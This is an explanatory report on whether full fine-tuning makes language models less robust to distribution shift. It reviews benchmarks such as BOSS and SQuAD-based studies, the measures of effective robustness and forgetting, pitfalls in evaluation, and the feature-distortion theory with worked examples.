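# Does full fine-tuning make language models less robust to distribution shift?

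## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and three meanings of lost robustness

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained language model further on examples of one task, such as labelling reviews by sentiment or finding the names in a legal document. A distribution shift occurs when the model then has to do the same task on a different kind of text. Since about 2021, several research groups have argued that full fine-tuning, the standard form, which updates every weight in the model, leaves it less robust to such shifts than other ways of adapting it. Much of the early evidence came from image models, and for language models the answer depends partly on what "less robust" means.

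In a typical case, reported in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a Google language model with about 740 million weights, to label Amazon product reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Its accuracy was 90.94% on Amazon reviews outside the training set, 75.16% on single sentences from film reviews, 49.90% on tweets, and 47.38% on DynaSent, a collection of sentences that its makers chose or wrote because sentiment models find them hard. Random guessing among three labels would get about a third right. The model did nearly as well or better on some other sources, scoring 89.25% on Yelp reviews and 92.69% on long film reviews from IMDb, although the IMDb set is easier because it has only two labels.

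Test data from the same source as the fine-tuning data is in-distribution (ID), here the unseen Amazon reviews. Test data for the same task from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD), here the tweets and film reviews. Both terms refer only to the fine-tuning data, so tweets are OOD for this classifier even if T5 was trained on some of them earlier. Yuan and colleagues caution that for models trained on huge public collections of text, it is hard to know which test sets are new relative to all their training data.

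The classifier is 41 points worse on tweets than on Amazon reviews. We can't tell from that gap alone whether fine-tuning did any damage, since tweets may be harder to classify, and T5 may have been worse at them before fine-tuning.

### Ways of adapting a pretrained model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict missing or next words in a large amount of general text. A classifier built from the pretrained model can be thought of as two parts. Nearly all of the network computes features, a vector of numbers that represents the input. The last layer, the head, maps those features to an answer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) writes this as f(x) = v · g_B(x), where x is the input, g_B(x) its features, B the weights that produce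 the features and v the head.

The head is often new, because pretraining supplies no layer for the task's labels, and a new head starts with random weights. It is also tiny. *SAFT* (Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues, 2024) added a head of about 17,000 weights to DeBERTa-large, a model with 434 million, to find names of people, places and organisations. Full fine-tuning adjusts B and v together by gradient descent on the task data. Linear probing trains only v and keeps B exactly as pretraining left it. Models that generate text can do without a new head. In the sentiment case, T5 writes its label as a word, and fine-tuning adjusts the weights it already has.

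One can also use a model without changing any of its weights. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains the input and perhaps an instruction, and the model answers from what it learned in pretraining. In-context learning adds a few solved examples to the prompt. These examples affect only the answer to that prompt.

Later sections cover several methods between these extremes. LP-FT runs linear probing first, then full fine-tuning starting from the learned head. Full fine-tuning can also use a smaller learning rate or a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights to limit how far the weights move. Prefix tuning and prompt tuning freeze the model and learn a few vectors that accompany the input. Adapters are small trainable modules placed between frozen layers. LoRA adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Sparse updating trains only a small share of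 the existing weights. Methods that train only a small set of added or selected weights are commonly called parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). Weight interpolation averages the weights of a fully fine-tuned model with those of the pretrained one.

### Robust compared with what

A model usually performs better after full fine-tuning than before it, even on unfamiliar text. Nguyen and colleagues tested T5-large before and after full fine-tuning on four tasks from Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, which has one ID dataset and three OOD datasets for each task. Average OOD accuracy rose from 37.87% to 56.15% on sentiment, from 54.31% to 65.23% on detecting toxic comments, and from 32.66% to 46.21% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On finding the answer to a question in a passage, the OOD score (F1, which gives credit for partial overlap with the right answer) rose from 20.45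 to 50.85.

On two individual datasets, however, fine-tuning lowered accuracy. It fell from 79.47% to 64.28% on AdvCivil, a set of toxic-comment examples altered to fool classifiers, and from 45.72% to 38.79% on ContractNLI, which is about contract clauses. Neither drop is strong evidence of a lost skill. The untuned model got only 14.90% right on the ordinary comments from which AdvCivil derives, which would fit a model calling nearly everything toxic. On ContractNLI, Yuan and colleagues found that T5-3B and T0-3B, neither trained on the task, both scored exactly 46.29%, as they would if each gave the same label every time.

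An older comparison also favours fine-tuned models. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa with earlier designs that lacked that kind of pretraining. On a test of sentence similarity, an older recurrent network lost over 35% of its performance when the source of the text changed, while RoBERTa improved slightly. A BERT model trained on transcribed telephone calls scored 81.4% on them, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversation. Some of these shifts were mild, though. For example, one pair of datasets, IMDb and SST, both contain film reviews, and Yuan and colleagues later measured their similarity in meaning at 84.62 on a scale where identical datasets score 100.

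So a fully fine-tuned model tends to do better OOD than the same model without fine-tuning, and better than models from before the pretraining era. But someone adapting a model has to choose between full fine-tuning and another method that would also learn the task, and neither comparison helps with that choice. The open question is how much OOD performance full fine-tuning loses relative to those other methods.

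### Three claims

People who say that full fine-tuning costs robustness may have any of three things in mind.

The most direct claim is that a fully fine-tuned model has lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on its task than the same pretrained model adapted another way. Kumar and colleagues made this claim for image models. Across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution (ID) and 59% OOD, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. They attribute the lower OOD accuracy to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data much more than those of other inputs. They expect this loss when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, but they also found cases where full fine-tuning was more accurate both ID and OOD.

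The little language evidence covered so far does not match the image result. In the name-finding experiment, the model that Nguyen and colleagues list as plain DeBERTa is actually a linear probe, since it has a trained head on frozen features. It averaged 42.1 F1 on the three OOD datasets, while full fine-tuning averaged 54.6. This is one model on one task, and the probe was also far behind on ID text, at 52.9 against 79.4, so a single layer may be too little to learn name-finding at all.

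The comparison between full fine-tuning and in-context learning can reverse when both use the same pretrained model. Yuan and colleagues recommend in-context learning with large models for out-of-distribution text, and their results offer some support. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with Amazon examples in its prompt, scored 68.88% on tweets, while a fully fine-tuned T5-3B scored 50.93%. But the two models differ in size and pretraining, and either difference could account for the gap. When T5-3B was itself given examples in its prompt, its accuracy on tweets stayed at the zero-shot level of 34.27%, well below its fine-tuned score. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and T5-3B was poor at in-context learning generally, so this result can't settle much about newer models.

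A different claim concerns effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD accuracy is above or below what fully fine-tuned models with the same ID accuracy typically reach. The idea came from research on images. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied it to more than 350 language models, using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the ID data and 15 other question-answering datasets as OOD data. Among fully fine-tuned models, those with higher ID scores had predictably higher OOD scores. Models that used zero-shot prompts or in-context learning mostly had higher OOD scores than this trend would predict.

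Full fine-tuning does look less robust by this measure, but only in a limited sense. Fully fine-tuned models define the baseline, so their effective robustness averages about zero by construction, and some other models lie above them. Those models don't necessarily get more OOD questions right. In the same study, the best in-context model had higher effective robustness than the fully fine-tuned model with the best SQuAD score, but the two did about equally well OOD, and the fully fine-tuned model did more than 10 points better ID.

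The plain gap between ID and OOD accuracy is another measure, which the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists separately from OOD accuracy. A model can narrow this gap just by getting worse on ID text.

The remaining claim is about forgetting, the loss of abilities outside the fine-tuned task. The test might now be arithmetic, programming or following an instruction about format, rather than sentiment on tweets. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua et al., 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that scores on general abilities had fallen by 33.2 points on average. Three of the 19 estimate the nutritional content of a meal from an English description. One of these fine-tuned models responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. When given text unrelated to food, the original models recognised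 that it was unrelated 98.8% of the time, and the fine-tuned models did so 22.6% of the time.

The table below uses invented figures to show how the three measures can lead to different conclusions. All three rows are based on the same pretrained model, which scores 70 on a set of unrelated tests.

| Adaptation | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Usual OOD accuracy of fully fine-tuned models at that ID accuracy | Effective robustness | Unrelated tests |
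|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 92 | 74 | 74 | 0 | 55 |
| Method B (changes no weights) | 82 | 72 | 64 | +8 | 70 |
| Method C (changes some weights) | 90 | 76 | 72 | +4 | 50 |

Full fine-tuning is two points more accurate than method B on OOD text, but it has lower effective robustness and forgets more. It is two points less accurate than method C on OOD text, but it forgets less. For a firm that only classifies tweets, method C is the best choice. A firm whose users also ask the model for other things might choose method B, which forgets least, and accept a few more misread tweets. Choosing by effective robustness alone would also favor method B, even though it has the lowest OOD accuracy of the three.

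### Why forgetting cannot stand in for OOD accuracy

Recent work on fine-tuning large language models mostly measures forgetting, because people use one general model for many purposes and easily notice when it loses unrelated abilities. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) argues that many long-standing weaknesses under changed test data remain unresolved, so the older practice of training on one dataset and testing on related ones is not outdated, even if it can look that way for general-purpose models.

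*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), is typical of the newer work. They fine-tuned models on MedCalc, which asks for clinical calculations from short patient notes, and on ESCI, which asks how well a product matches a shopper's query. They tested each model on held-out examples from the same dataset and on general benchmarks of instruction-following, school mathematics and programming. In this report's terms, the first test measures ID accuracy and the second measures forgetting. An OOD test of the task would need something like the same calculations on patient notes from another source.

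The difference is easy to miss because of the terms these papers use. Lin and colleagues describe the drop in performance on general benchmarks as damage to a model's "generalization capabilities", and *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) uses "robustness" and "cross-domain generalization" to mean preserving non-target abilities. A reader who searches for evidence on distribution shift will find these papers and may easily mistake their results for measurements of OOD accuracy.

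How much a model has forgotten does not show how well it performs a task on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. An untuned model has forgotten nothing, yet untuned T5-large averaged 37.87% on OOD sentiment. Tang and colleagues tested their nutrition models on meal descriptions in languages other than English, which were outside the training data. The fine-tuned models gave clearly better estimates, with an average error of 59.6 compared with 85.6 for the original models. But they answered in the language of the description, as the prompt asked, only 1.9% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the original models. Whether a study reported a gain or a collapse would therefore depend on which of the two it scored. Both comparisons are with the original models, so neither shows how full fine-tuning compares with another way of teaching the task.

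The mechanisms may also differ. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Kotha and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces rather than erasing its ability to do other tasks. If that is right, some forgetting consists of the model treating every input as an instance of the fine-tuned task. This would make it respond badly to a greeting, but it need not hurt performance on unfamiliar examples of the fine-tuned task, because there the assumption is correct.

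## How to test whether fine-tuning has cost a language model robustness

Testing whether full fine-tuning has made a model less robust requires adapting the same pretrained model in several ways and scoring every version on the same test sets. The test has six steps.

1. Choose one in-distribution (ID) dataset and several out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets for the same task, and map them all to the same labels.
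2. Score the untuned model on every dataset, both with an instruction alone and with a few solved examples in the prompt.
3. Train a linear probe, a set of fully fine-tuned models at different learning rates, and at least one method that keeps the pretrained weights frozen, such as LoRA.
4. Choose the learning rate, the stopping point and the wording of any prompt on held-out ID data, without looking at OOD scores.
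5. Repeat every training run with several random seeds.
6. Report ID and OOD accuracy side by side, with a separate figure for each OOD dataset.

The untuned model's score measures how much of the task it could do before training. If the linear probe beats full fine-tuning on OOD text, the pretrained features held useful information that the fully fine-tuned model lost or stopped using. If LoRA learns the ID task as well as full fine-tuning and does better OOD, updating every weight is a plausible cause of the difference.

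Labels need to be matched carefully across datasets. Amazon reviews have one to five stars, so Yuan and colleagues kept only those with one, three or five and treated them as negative, neutral and positive. They ruled out IMDb as a training set because it has no neutral reviews, so a model trained on it would never learn to predict that label. Labels with the same name can also differ in meaning. In the same benchmark, the ID toxicity data are public comments that count as toxic if their toxicity score is at least 0.5, while one OOD set consists of tweets labeled for explicit and implicit hate. A model could lose accuracy on the tweets just by applying the definition of toxicity it learned from the comments.

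A test of full fine-tuning should try several learning rates, because a single bad choice can make the method look worse than it is. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, which covers 19 fine-tuned models, scores at the default rates varied a lot between random seeds. The researchers then tried six rates between 0.000001 and 0.0005 for each model and kept the one with the lowest training loss after 1,000 steps. This made training stable, and they needed only in-distribution data to choose the rate.

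The size of the test sets limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. The SST film-review set has 1,067 sentences, so an accuracy of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. Counting the sentences that only one of two methods gets right is more precise than comparing their average accuracies.

### Calculating effective robustness

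One method is often less accurate than another on ID data but more accurate on OOD data, or less accurate on both by different amounts, which makes their robustness hard to compare. Effective robustness corrects for the difference in ID accuracy. It is a model's observed OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy expected of a fully fine-tuned model with the same ID accuracy.

Researchers find the expected value by plotting many fully fine-tuned models by their ID and OOD accuracy and fitting a line. Awadalla and colleagues use logit axes, following earlier work on images. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Logit axes stretch the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain, and the models plotted on them lie roughly along a straight line.

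Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line is

logit(OOD) = 0.8 × logit(ID) − 0.6

and that a tuned model scores 90% ID. Its ID logit is 2.197, so its predicted OOD logit is 0.8 × 2.197 − 0.6 = 1.158. Converting back with 1 / (1 + e^(−1.158)) gives a predicted accuracy of 76.1%. If the model actually scores 78%, its effective robustness is +1.9 points.

A prompted model scores 80% ID, which is a logit of 1.386. Its predicted OOD logit is 0.509, which corresponds to a score of 62.5%. It actually scores 72% OOD, so its effective robustness is +9.5 points.

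The prompted model is much more robust by this measure, but it is less accurate on both datasets, by 10 points ID and 6 points OOD. The tuned model is therefore the better choice for someone who only needs accurate labels. Still, the prompted model's robustness suggests that prompting keeps something that full fine-tuning usually loses. If so, a prompted model with better ID accuracy might beat both models.

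Fitting the line requires many fully fine-tuned models whose ID accuracy varies widely. Someone with only one pretrained model can get that variation by training on fewer examples or stopping early, although the resulting models may not follow the same line as larger or better-trained ones. The measure is also least reliable at low ID accuracy, where it is used most. Prompted models often score well below any properly trained model on ID data, and predictions in that range depend on a few weak fine-tuned models.

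### Question answering: more than 350 models

Awadalla and colleagues compared models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Their in-distribution dataset was SQuAD, in which the answer to each question is a stretch of text from the passage. Their 15 out-of-distribution datasets draw on sources such as Reddit, Amazon reviews, the New York Times, CNN, medical articles, school textbooks, film plots and quiz shows. They measured performance by F1 score; people get about 95 on SQuAD.

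Nearly every model did worse out of distribution than in distribution. Fully fine-tuned models followed a single trend, whether they were encoders like BERT, text generators like GPT-2, or combinations of the two like T5. Models used with zero-shot prompts or in-context learning were well above this trend.

The best in-context model did about as well OOD as the best fully fine-tuned one, so its extra effective robustness came entirely from its lower ID score. The study may understate what prompting can do, because it cut each test passage in the in-context prompts to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could remove the answer from a long passage.

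GPT models fine-tuned on small samples of SQuAD showed the clearest sign of robustness falling during fine-tuning. As the number of training questions rose from 16 to 1,024, their ID scores went up and their effective robustness went down. Their OOD scores may still have risen, because effective robustness falls whenever OOD accuracy rises by less than predicted. For example, if a model goes from 60% ID and 58% OOD to 80% ID and 68% OOD, it gains 10 points OOD. But the OOD accuracy predicted by the invented line above rises from 43.2% to 62.5%, so the model's effective robustness drops from +14.8 to +5.5.

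The way a model gives its answer also affected robustness. The usual method for SQuAD adds a new head that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Prompt fine-tuning, as Awadalla and colleagues call the alternative, adds no head and trains the model to write the answer out. With small training samples, models with the new head followed much the same trend as fully fine-tuned models, while prompt fine-tuned models were more robust than any other trained group. Prompt fine-tuning also gave more robust models than the new head when both used the full SQuAD training set. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that a model trained to generate its answers keeps some of the robustness it had before training.

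Both methods can update every pretrained weight, as full fine-tuning does, so a difference between them can't come from the number of weights updated. It more likely comes from the new head, or from how much the training task differs from the pretraining task.

Adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA, which freeze most of the model's weights, were neither noticeably more nor less robust than full fine-tuning, with either way of answering. But the training recipes differed. With a span head, the methods that froze weights trained for up to 15 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.0001, while full fine-tuning used two passes at 0.00003. The result therefore compares typical uses of each method, and freezing alone could have a somewhat different effect.

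RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to improve robustness, also stayed on the ordinary trend. Among fully fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size was not strongly related to effective robustness, although the largest GPT-2 has only about 1.5 billion parameters. The two GPT models that stood out after training on small samples both had more than a billion parameters and were larger than every other model in that group, so the study could not separate the effects of size and architecture.

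Results varied across the 15 datasets that were averaged. On new Wikipedia passages, every model did nearly as well as on SQuAD, so there was little room for differences in robustness. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with text from Google results, prompting gave extra robustness only to the large models GPT-J and OPT-175B. Awadalla and colleagues trained most of their fully fine-tuned models only once, but they repeated RoBERTa-large six times and found negligible differences in effective robustness. They didn't repeat the study with another in-distribution dataset, so the findings are about models trained on questions about Wikipedia.

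### BOSS: harder shifts on five tasks

Yuan and colleagues thought many earlier tests used OOD data too similar to the training data. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks. *Robustness in Large Language Models* still listed it in 2025 as a notable test of OOD performance. Nguyen and colleagues used it to compare LoRA and sparse updates with full fine-tuning.

Yuan and colleagues began with datasets from Papers with Code, Kaggle and a large archive of language research. For each task, they needed a large and varied ID dataset. They chose Amazon for sentiment because its reviews cover 29 product categories and it has 10,000 training examples for each label, while the tweet and SST film review datasets were too small. For the OOD sets, they generally took no more than one from each text source and avoided those close in meaning to the ID data. They measured closeness by converting every text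 into a vector with a separate model, averaging the vectors for each dataset, and comparing the averages.

Finally, they trained a model on the ID dataset and prioritized the OOD candidates on which it lost the most accuracy. They dropped a set of posts from an extremist forum because the toxicity model still scored 80.43% on them, and a set of new SQuAD-style questions because the question-answering model scored 89.02.

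This last step makes BOSS a demanding but unrepresentative test, so its average drop in performance is a poor estimate of the drop from a typical change of text source. The step may also bias comparisons against full fine-tuning, because datasets were chosen partly because a fully fine-tuned model did badly on them, with no similar selection against prompted models.

The table shows the datasets and the results for a tuned model and a prompted model. The tuned model is a fully fine-tuned T5, or DeBERTa for finding names. The prompted model is text-davinci-003 with examples from the ID dataset. Each OOD score is an average over three datasets.

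| Task | ID dataset | OOD datasets | Tuned model, ID / OOD | Prompted model, ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval tweets, SST | 90.9 / 57.5 | 84.6 / 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | 88.6 / 59.6 | 78.2 / 68.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | 89.4 / 45.5 | 71.2 / 53.2 |
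| Finding names | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | 79.9 / 54.2 | 48.6 / 48.5 |
| Question answering | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | 93.1 / 50.8 | 82.3 / 60.6 |

Yuan and colleagues also report a slightly different set of scores for the tuned toxicity model, in which its OOD average is 63.4, still below the prompted model's.

The tuned models were better ID on every task. The prompted model was better OOD on four of the five tasks, but on only nine of the 15 individual datasets. It was 10 points behind on WANLI and 9 points behind on NewsQA. Much of its lead in question answering came from SearchQA, where it scored 69.55 against 37.47. A large model may know the answers to many quiz questions without reading the passage, so that lead could reflect knowledge more than robustness.

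Yuan and colleagues prefer in-context learning for OOD text, but their results support this only for OpenAI's models. LLaMA-7B, with examples in its prompt, had a lower OOD average than fully fine-tuned T5-3B on all five tasks. On sentiment, it averaged 52.3%, compared with 58.7% for T5-3B, which has less than half as many parameters.

Adding examples from the out-of-distribution datasets to the prompts lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy from 68.88% to 65.14% on tweets and from 77.23% to 73.95% on SST. The exception was question answering, where such examples generally helped.

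Robustness training did little better here than in the SQuAD study. None of the five methods helped on all the datasets of a task. FreeLB helped most often, beating plain fine-tuning on more than half of the datasets. It raised accuracy on AdvCivil from 57.47% to 63.55% but lowered the CoNLL score from 69.10 to 66.66.

### When one line does not fit

Yuan and colleagues also used BOSS to test whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. They produced weaker and stronger models by varying the model size and the number of training steps, examples and trainable weights. For sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and most of the toxicity data, OOD scores rose steadily with ID scores, though more slowly. The sentiment results formed two lines, a flatter one that mainly fitted T5-small and a steeper one for the larger T5 models.

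In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly, then much faster once ID scores were high. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work only on the ID data and learn the real task later. Part of this curve may come from the axes, because they plotted ordinary percentages. The straight logit line in the example above also curves upward when plotted that way. Going from 50% to 60% ID raises its predicted OOD score by 7.7 points, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by 13.6.

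On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, out-of-distribution accuracy first fell and then rose. Yuan and colleagues think weaker models were learning to look for shared words, which often works on MNLI and fails elsewhere. On ANLI, however, the fall and rise both occur between about 28% and 38% accuracy, close to chance for three labels. Yuan and colleagues also removed outliers by hand before fitting their lines, so the patterns may look cleaner than the data were.

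AdvCivil did not fit any of these patterns. The better a model became on ordinary comments, the worse it did on the altered ones.

Effective robustness depends on a reliable trend between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, so it helps to plot the fully fine-tuned models before calculating it. If the points form a V or two separate lines, a single OOD prediction at a given ID accuracy means little, and the raw ID and OOD scores are better evidence.

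### In-context learning and fine-tuning at equal size

Comparisons so far have mostly been between large prompted models and smaller tuned ones. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They used seven sizes of OPT, Meta's family of open models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave both methods the same number of examples, 16 in the main experiments, and drew ten different sets of examples.

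They trained models on MNLI and RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them out of distribution on part of HANS. HANS contains sentence pairs that share their words but may differ in meaning. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge", and a model that relies only on shared words will get this wrong. They also trained models on pairs of duplicate questions and tested them on a harder set, but most models did no better there than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

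The table shows how many points fine-tuning was ahead of in-context learning on HANS when Mosbach and colleagues chose the fine-tuned models using in-distribution data.

| OPT size | After RTE | After MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

In the four smaller sizes, fine-tuning and in-context learning were within three points of each other. But with examples from RTE, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model by nine points. Someone who compared only those two models would conclude that in-context learning was more robust, even though most of the difference came from size.

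Mosbach and colleagues go further and conclude that fine-tuning also did better at 30 billion parameters, both ID and OOD. That conclusion seems to depend on their main plots, for which they selected tuned models by OOD score. When the models are selected on ID data, which is the fairer test, the result at 30 billion is roughly a tie.

They found a similar pattern in Pythia, another family of open models. At equal size, fine-tuning led by 2 to 8 points after RTE, except at 2.8 billion parameters, where the methods tied.

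More training data improved the larger OPT models' OOD accuracy, up to the maximum of 128 examples. Awadalla and colleagues saw effective robustness, a different quantity, fall as their training samples grew. Both results can be true if OOD accuracy rises more slowly than expected from the ID score.

Two other findings are consistent across the studies. Mosbach and colleagues got better results overall when they used the model's existing output layer than when they gave the model a new head, and LoRA performed much like training every weight.

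The study is good evidence that in-context learning is not always more robust than fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about how well full-scale fine-tuning handles a change of text source, because it used at most 128 training examples and a test set built to expose one shortcut.

### How the test can mislead

Some pairs of datasets are too easy to reveal a difference. *Whispers of Doubt* collected 101 combinations of training and test data from research papers published between 2020 and 2022. For 14 of the OOD combinations, at least one fine-tuned model scored over 90% ID and lost no more than three points OOD. After training on SST-2, a two-label set of film-review sentences, T5-11B scored 95.99% on SST-2 and 95.30% on IMDb. After training on MNLI, it scored 91.46% on MNLI and 90.16% on SNLI, another inference dataset.

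When the loss is this small, no method has much room to improve on full fine-tuning. But a small model might struggle with some of these pairs, because the criterion requires only one of the 19 models to succeed.

GLUE-X partly illustrates this problem. It combines eight training datasets with 16 evaluation datasets, according to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). *Whispers of Doubt* points out that GLUE-X includes SNLI and a second version of MNLI, on which models trained on MNLI already do well, and leaves out a set of inferences about dialogue on which they do badly. Yuan and colleagues object that its makers chose datasets mainly by popularity. An average over GLUE-X could make a method look harmless because several of the shifts are mild.

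In *Whispers of Doubt*, every combination with OOD accuracy below 44% used a challenge set, which is a set of examples designed to make models fail. Poor results on these examples may be weak evidence of how a model handles a move from product reviews to tweets, so a useful test should include ordinary changes of source and report them separately.

A model can also score well on a test set by giving nearly every input the same label. On BOSS, LLaMA-7B with examples in its prompt got 89.70% right on Civil Comments, slightly more than the tuned model, but only 20.17% on AdvCivil. T0-3B, a model trained on many tasks with prompts, got 10.60% on Civil Comments and 80.92% on AdvCivil. This is probably because LLaMA-7B labeled nearly everything harmless and T0-3B labeled nearly everything toxic, while most Civil Comments are harmless and most AdvCivil examples are toxic. T0-3B would still get an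 extraordinarily high score for effective robustness.

Researchers can catch a model that gives every input the same label by reporting the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, as Mosbach and colleagues do in their plots, and by counting how often the model gives each answer. Reporting accuracy for each label separately also helps, since a model that labels every comment "toxic" gets every toxic comment right and every harmless one wrong.

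Using OOD data to choose settings can also change the result. When Mosbach and colleagues chose among saved versions of a model by ID accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS, but smaller ones also did well when they chose by HANS accuracy. With the second method, seven of ten runs of the 2.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on RTE scored at least as well OOD as ID. Training had produced versions that did well OOD, but choosing by ID accuracy missed them.

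Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 labelled out-of-distribution examples were enough to tell good versions of a 13-billion-parameter model from bad ones. Accuracy on those 50 had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set. A firm that can label 50 examples of the text its model will handle should probably use them to choose which version to deploy. It then needs different examples for the final test, and it should give every method the same help with selection. Otherwise, a method with more saved versions to choose from has an unfair advantage.

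The last difficulty is that the pretrained model may have already seen the test data. The OOD results in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) rely on the explicit assumption that the models had seen neither test dataset. Yuan and colleagues say that researchers can confirm only temporal shifts for large models, and they recommend testing on data published after pretraining ended. Comparing methods on the same pretrained model reduces the problem because every version starts with the same exposure, but a method that changes the model less may also preserve more memorised answers.

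This problem gets worse as the benchmarks age. BOSS's datasets were all public by 2023, and the pretraining data of later models may include many of them, with their labels. *Whispers of Doubt* and the studies by Awadalla, Yuan, Mosbach and their colleagues cover no model released after 2023. Someone choosing a method for a current open model can use these studies' procedures, but should rerun them with newer test data before relying on the published rankings.

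## Why updating every weight can distort pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues attribute feature distortion to full fine-tuning's training of the features and the head together on only in-distribution (ID) examples. They prove that this can lead to high out-of-distribution (OOD) error in a network much simpler than any language model, and they support the result with experiments on images. How far it applies to language models depends on whether they meet the conditions of the proof.

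### Features change only where there is training data

The simplified network computes f(x) = v · Bx, where x is a list of d numbers, B is a matrix that turns them into k features, and v is the head, a list of k weights. The network is trained to predict a number y by reducing the squared error (v · Bx − y)², summed over the training examples.

Kumar and colleagues assume that there are many directions in which the training inputs don't vary. In their example, each input has 10,000 numbers and 100 features, and the training data vary in only 5,000 directions. If the inputs were word counts, a word that never appears in the training reviews would be one of the missing directions.

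The gradient of the error with respect to B is

∇_B L = 2 Σᵢ (v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ

where i runs over the training examples. Every term contains a training input xᵢ. If a direction u is perpendicular to all of them, then xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i, and the update leaves Bu, the features for u, exactly as they were. This holds for any learning rate and any number of steps. In the word-count case, the column of B for the missing word keeps its pretrained values throughout.

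However, fine-tuning fits the head to the changed features of the training data, and the model applies the same head to every input, including those whose features have not changed.

### A worked example

Suppose that each input x has two numbers and the pretrained model computes one feature from them, B·x, with B = (0.8, 0.6). The head is a single weight that multiplies this feature to give the prediction. The correct answer always equals the feature, so the pretrained feature is perfect and the correct head is 1. The only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 0.8, and the head starts at 0.

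Linear probing keeps B fixed and solves v × 0.8 = 0.8 for the head v. The solution, v = 1, gives the correct output for every input.

Fine-tuning can change v and the first entry of B, called b₁ here, but the second entry stays at 0.6. With very small steps, v changes at a rate proportional to b₁, and b₁ changes at a rate proportional to v, with the same factor. So v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts, and v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. Training ends when v × b₁ = 0.8. Both conditions hold at b₁ = 1.087 and v = 0.736.

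The tuned model is right on the training example, but for x = (0, 1) it predicts 0.736 × 0.6 = 0.442 instead of the correct 0.6. The feature grew along the training direction, so the model fit the training example before the head reached 1. Stopping training earlier would not help, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.736 and the prediction for (0, 1) rises with it.

The starting head determines the size of the error:

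| Starting head | Final b₁ | Final head | Prediction for (0, 1); correct answer 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.087 | 0.736 | 0.442 |
| 0.5 | 1.009 | 0.793 | 0.476 |
| 0.9 | 0.848 | 0.943 | 0.566 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 1.882 | 1.129 |

If the head starts at the correct value, there is no error to reduce, so fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged. LP-FT, the subject of the next section, trains the head first for this reason.

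### The lower bound on OOD error

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 extends the example to any number of features and training inputs. At every moment of fine-tuning, the OOD error satisfies

√L_OOD ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ_max / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

L_OOD is the mean squared error on OOD inputs. Σ describes how those inputs vary, and σ_min(Σ) is the amount of variation in the direction where they vary least. The vector w⋆ combines the ideal features and the ideal head v⋆ into one set of weights, and ‖w⋆‖ is its length. Three other quantities matter most.

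The first is ε, the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones, ignoring differences that a rotation would remove. If the features are perfect, ε is 0, and fine-tuning has a positive OOD error whenever the rest of the bracket is positive. Worse features weaken the bound because the proof can't rule out that errors from pretraining and fine-tuning might happen to cancel.

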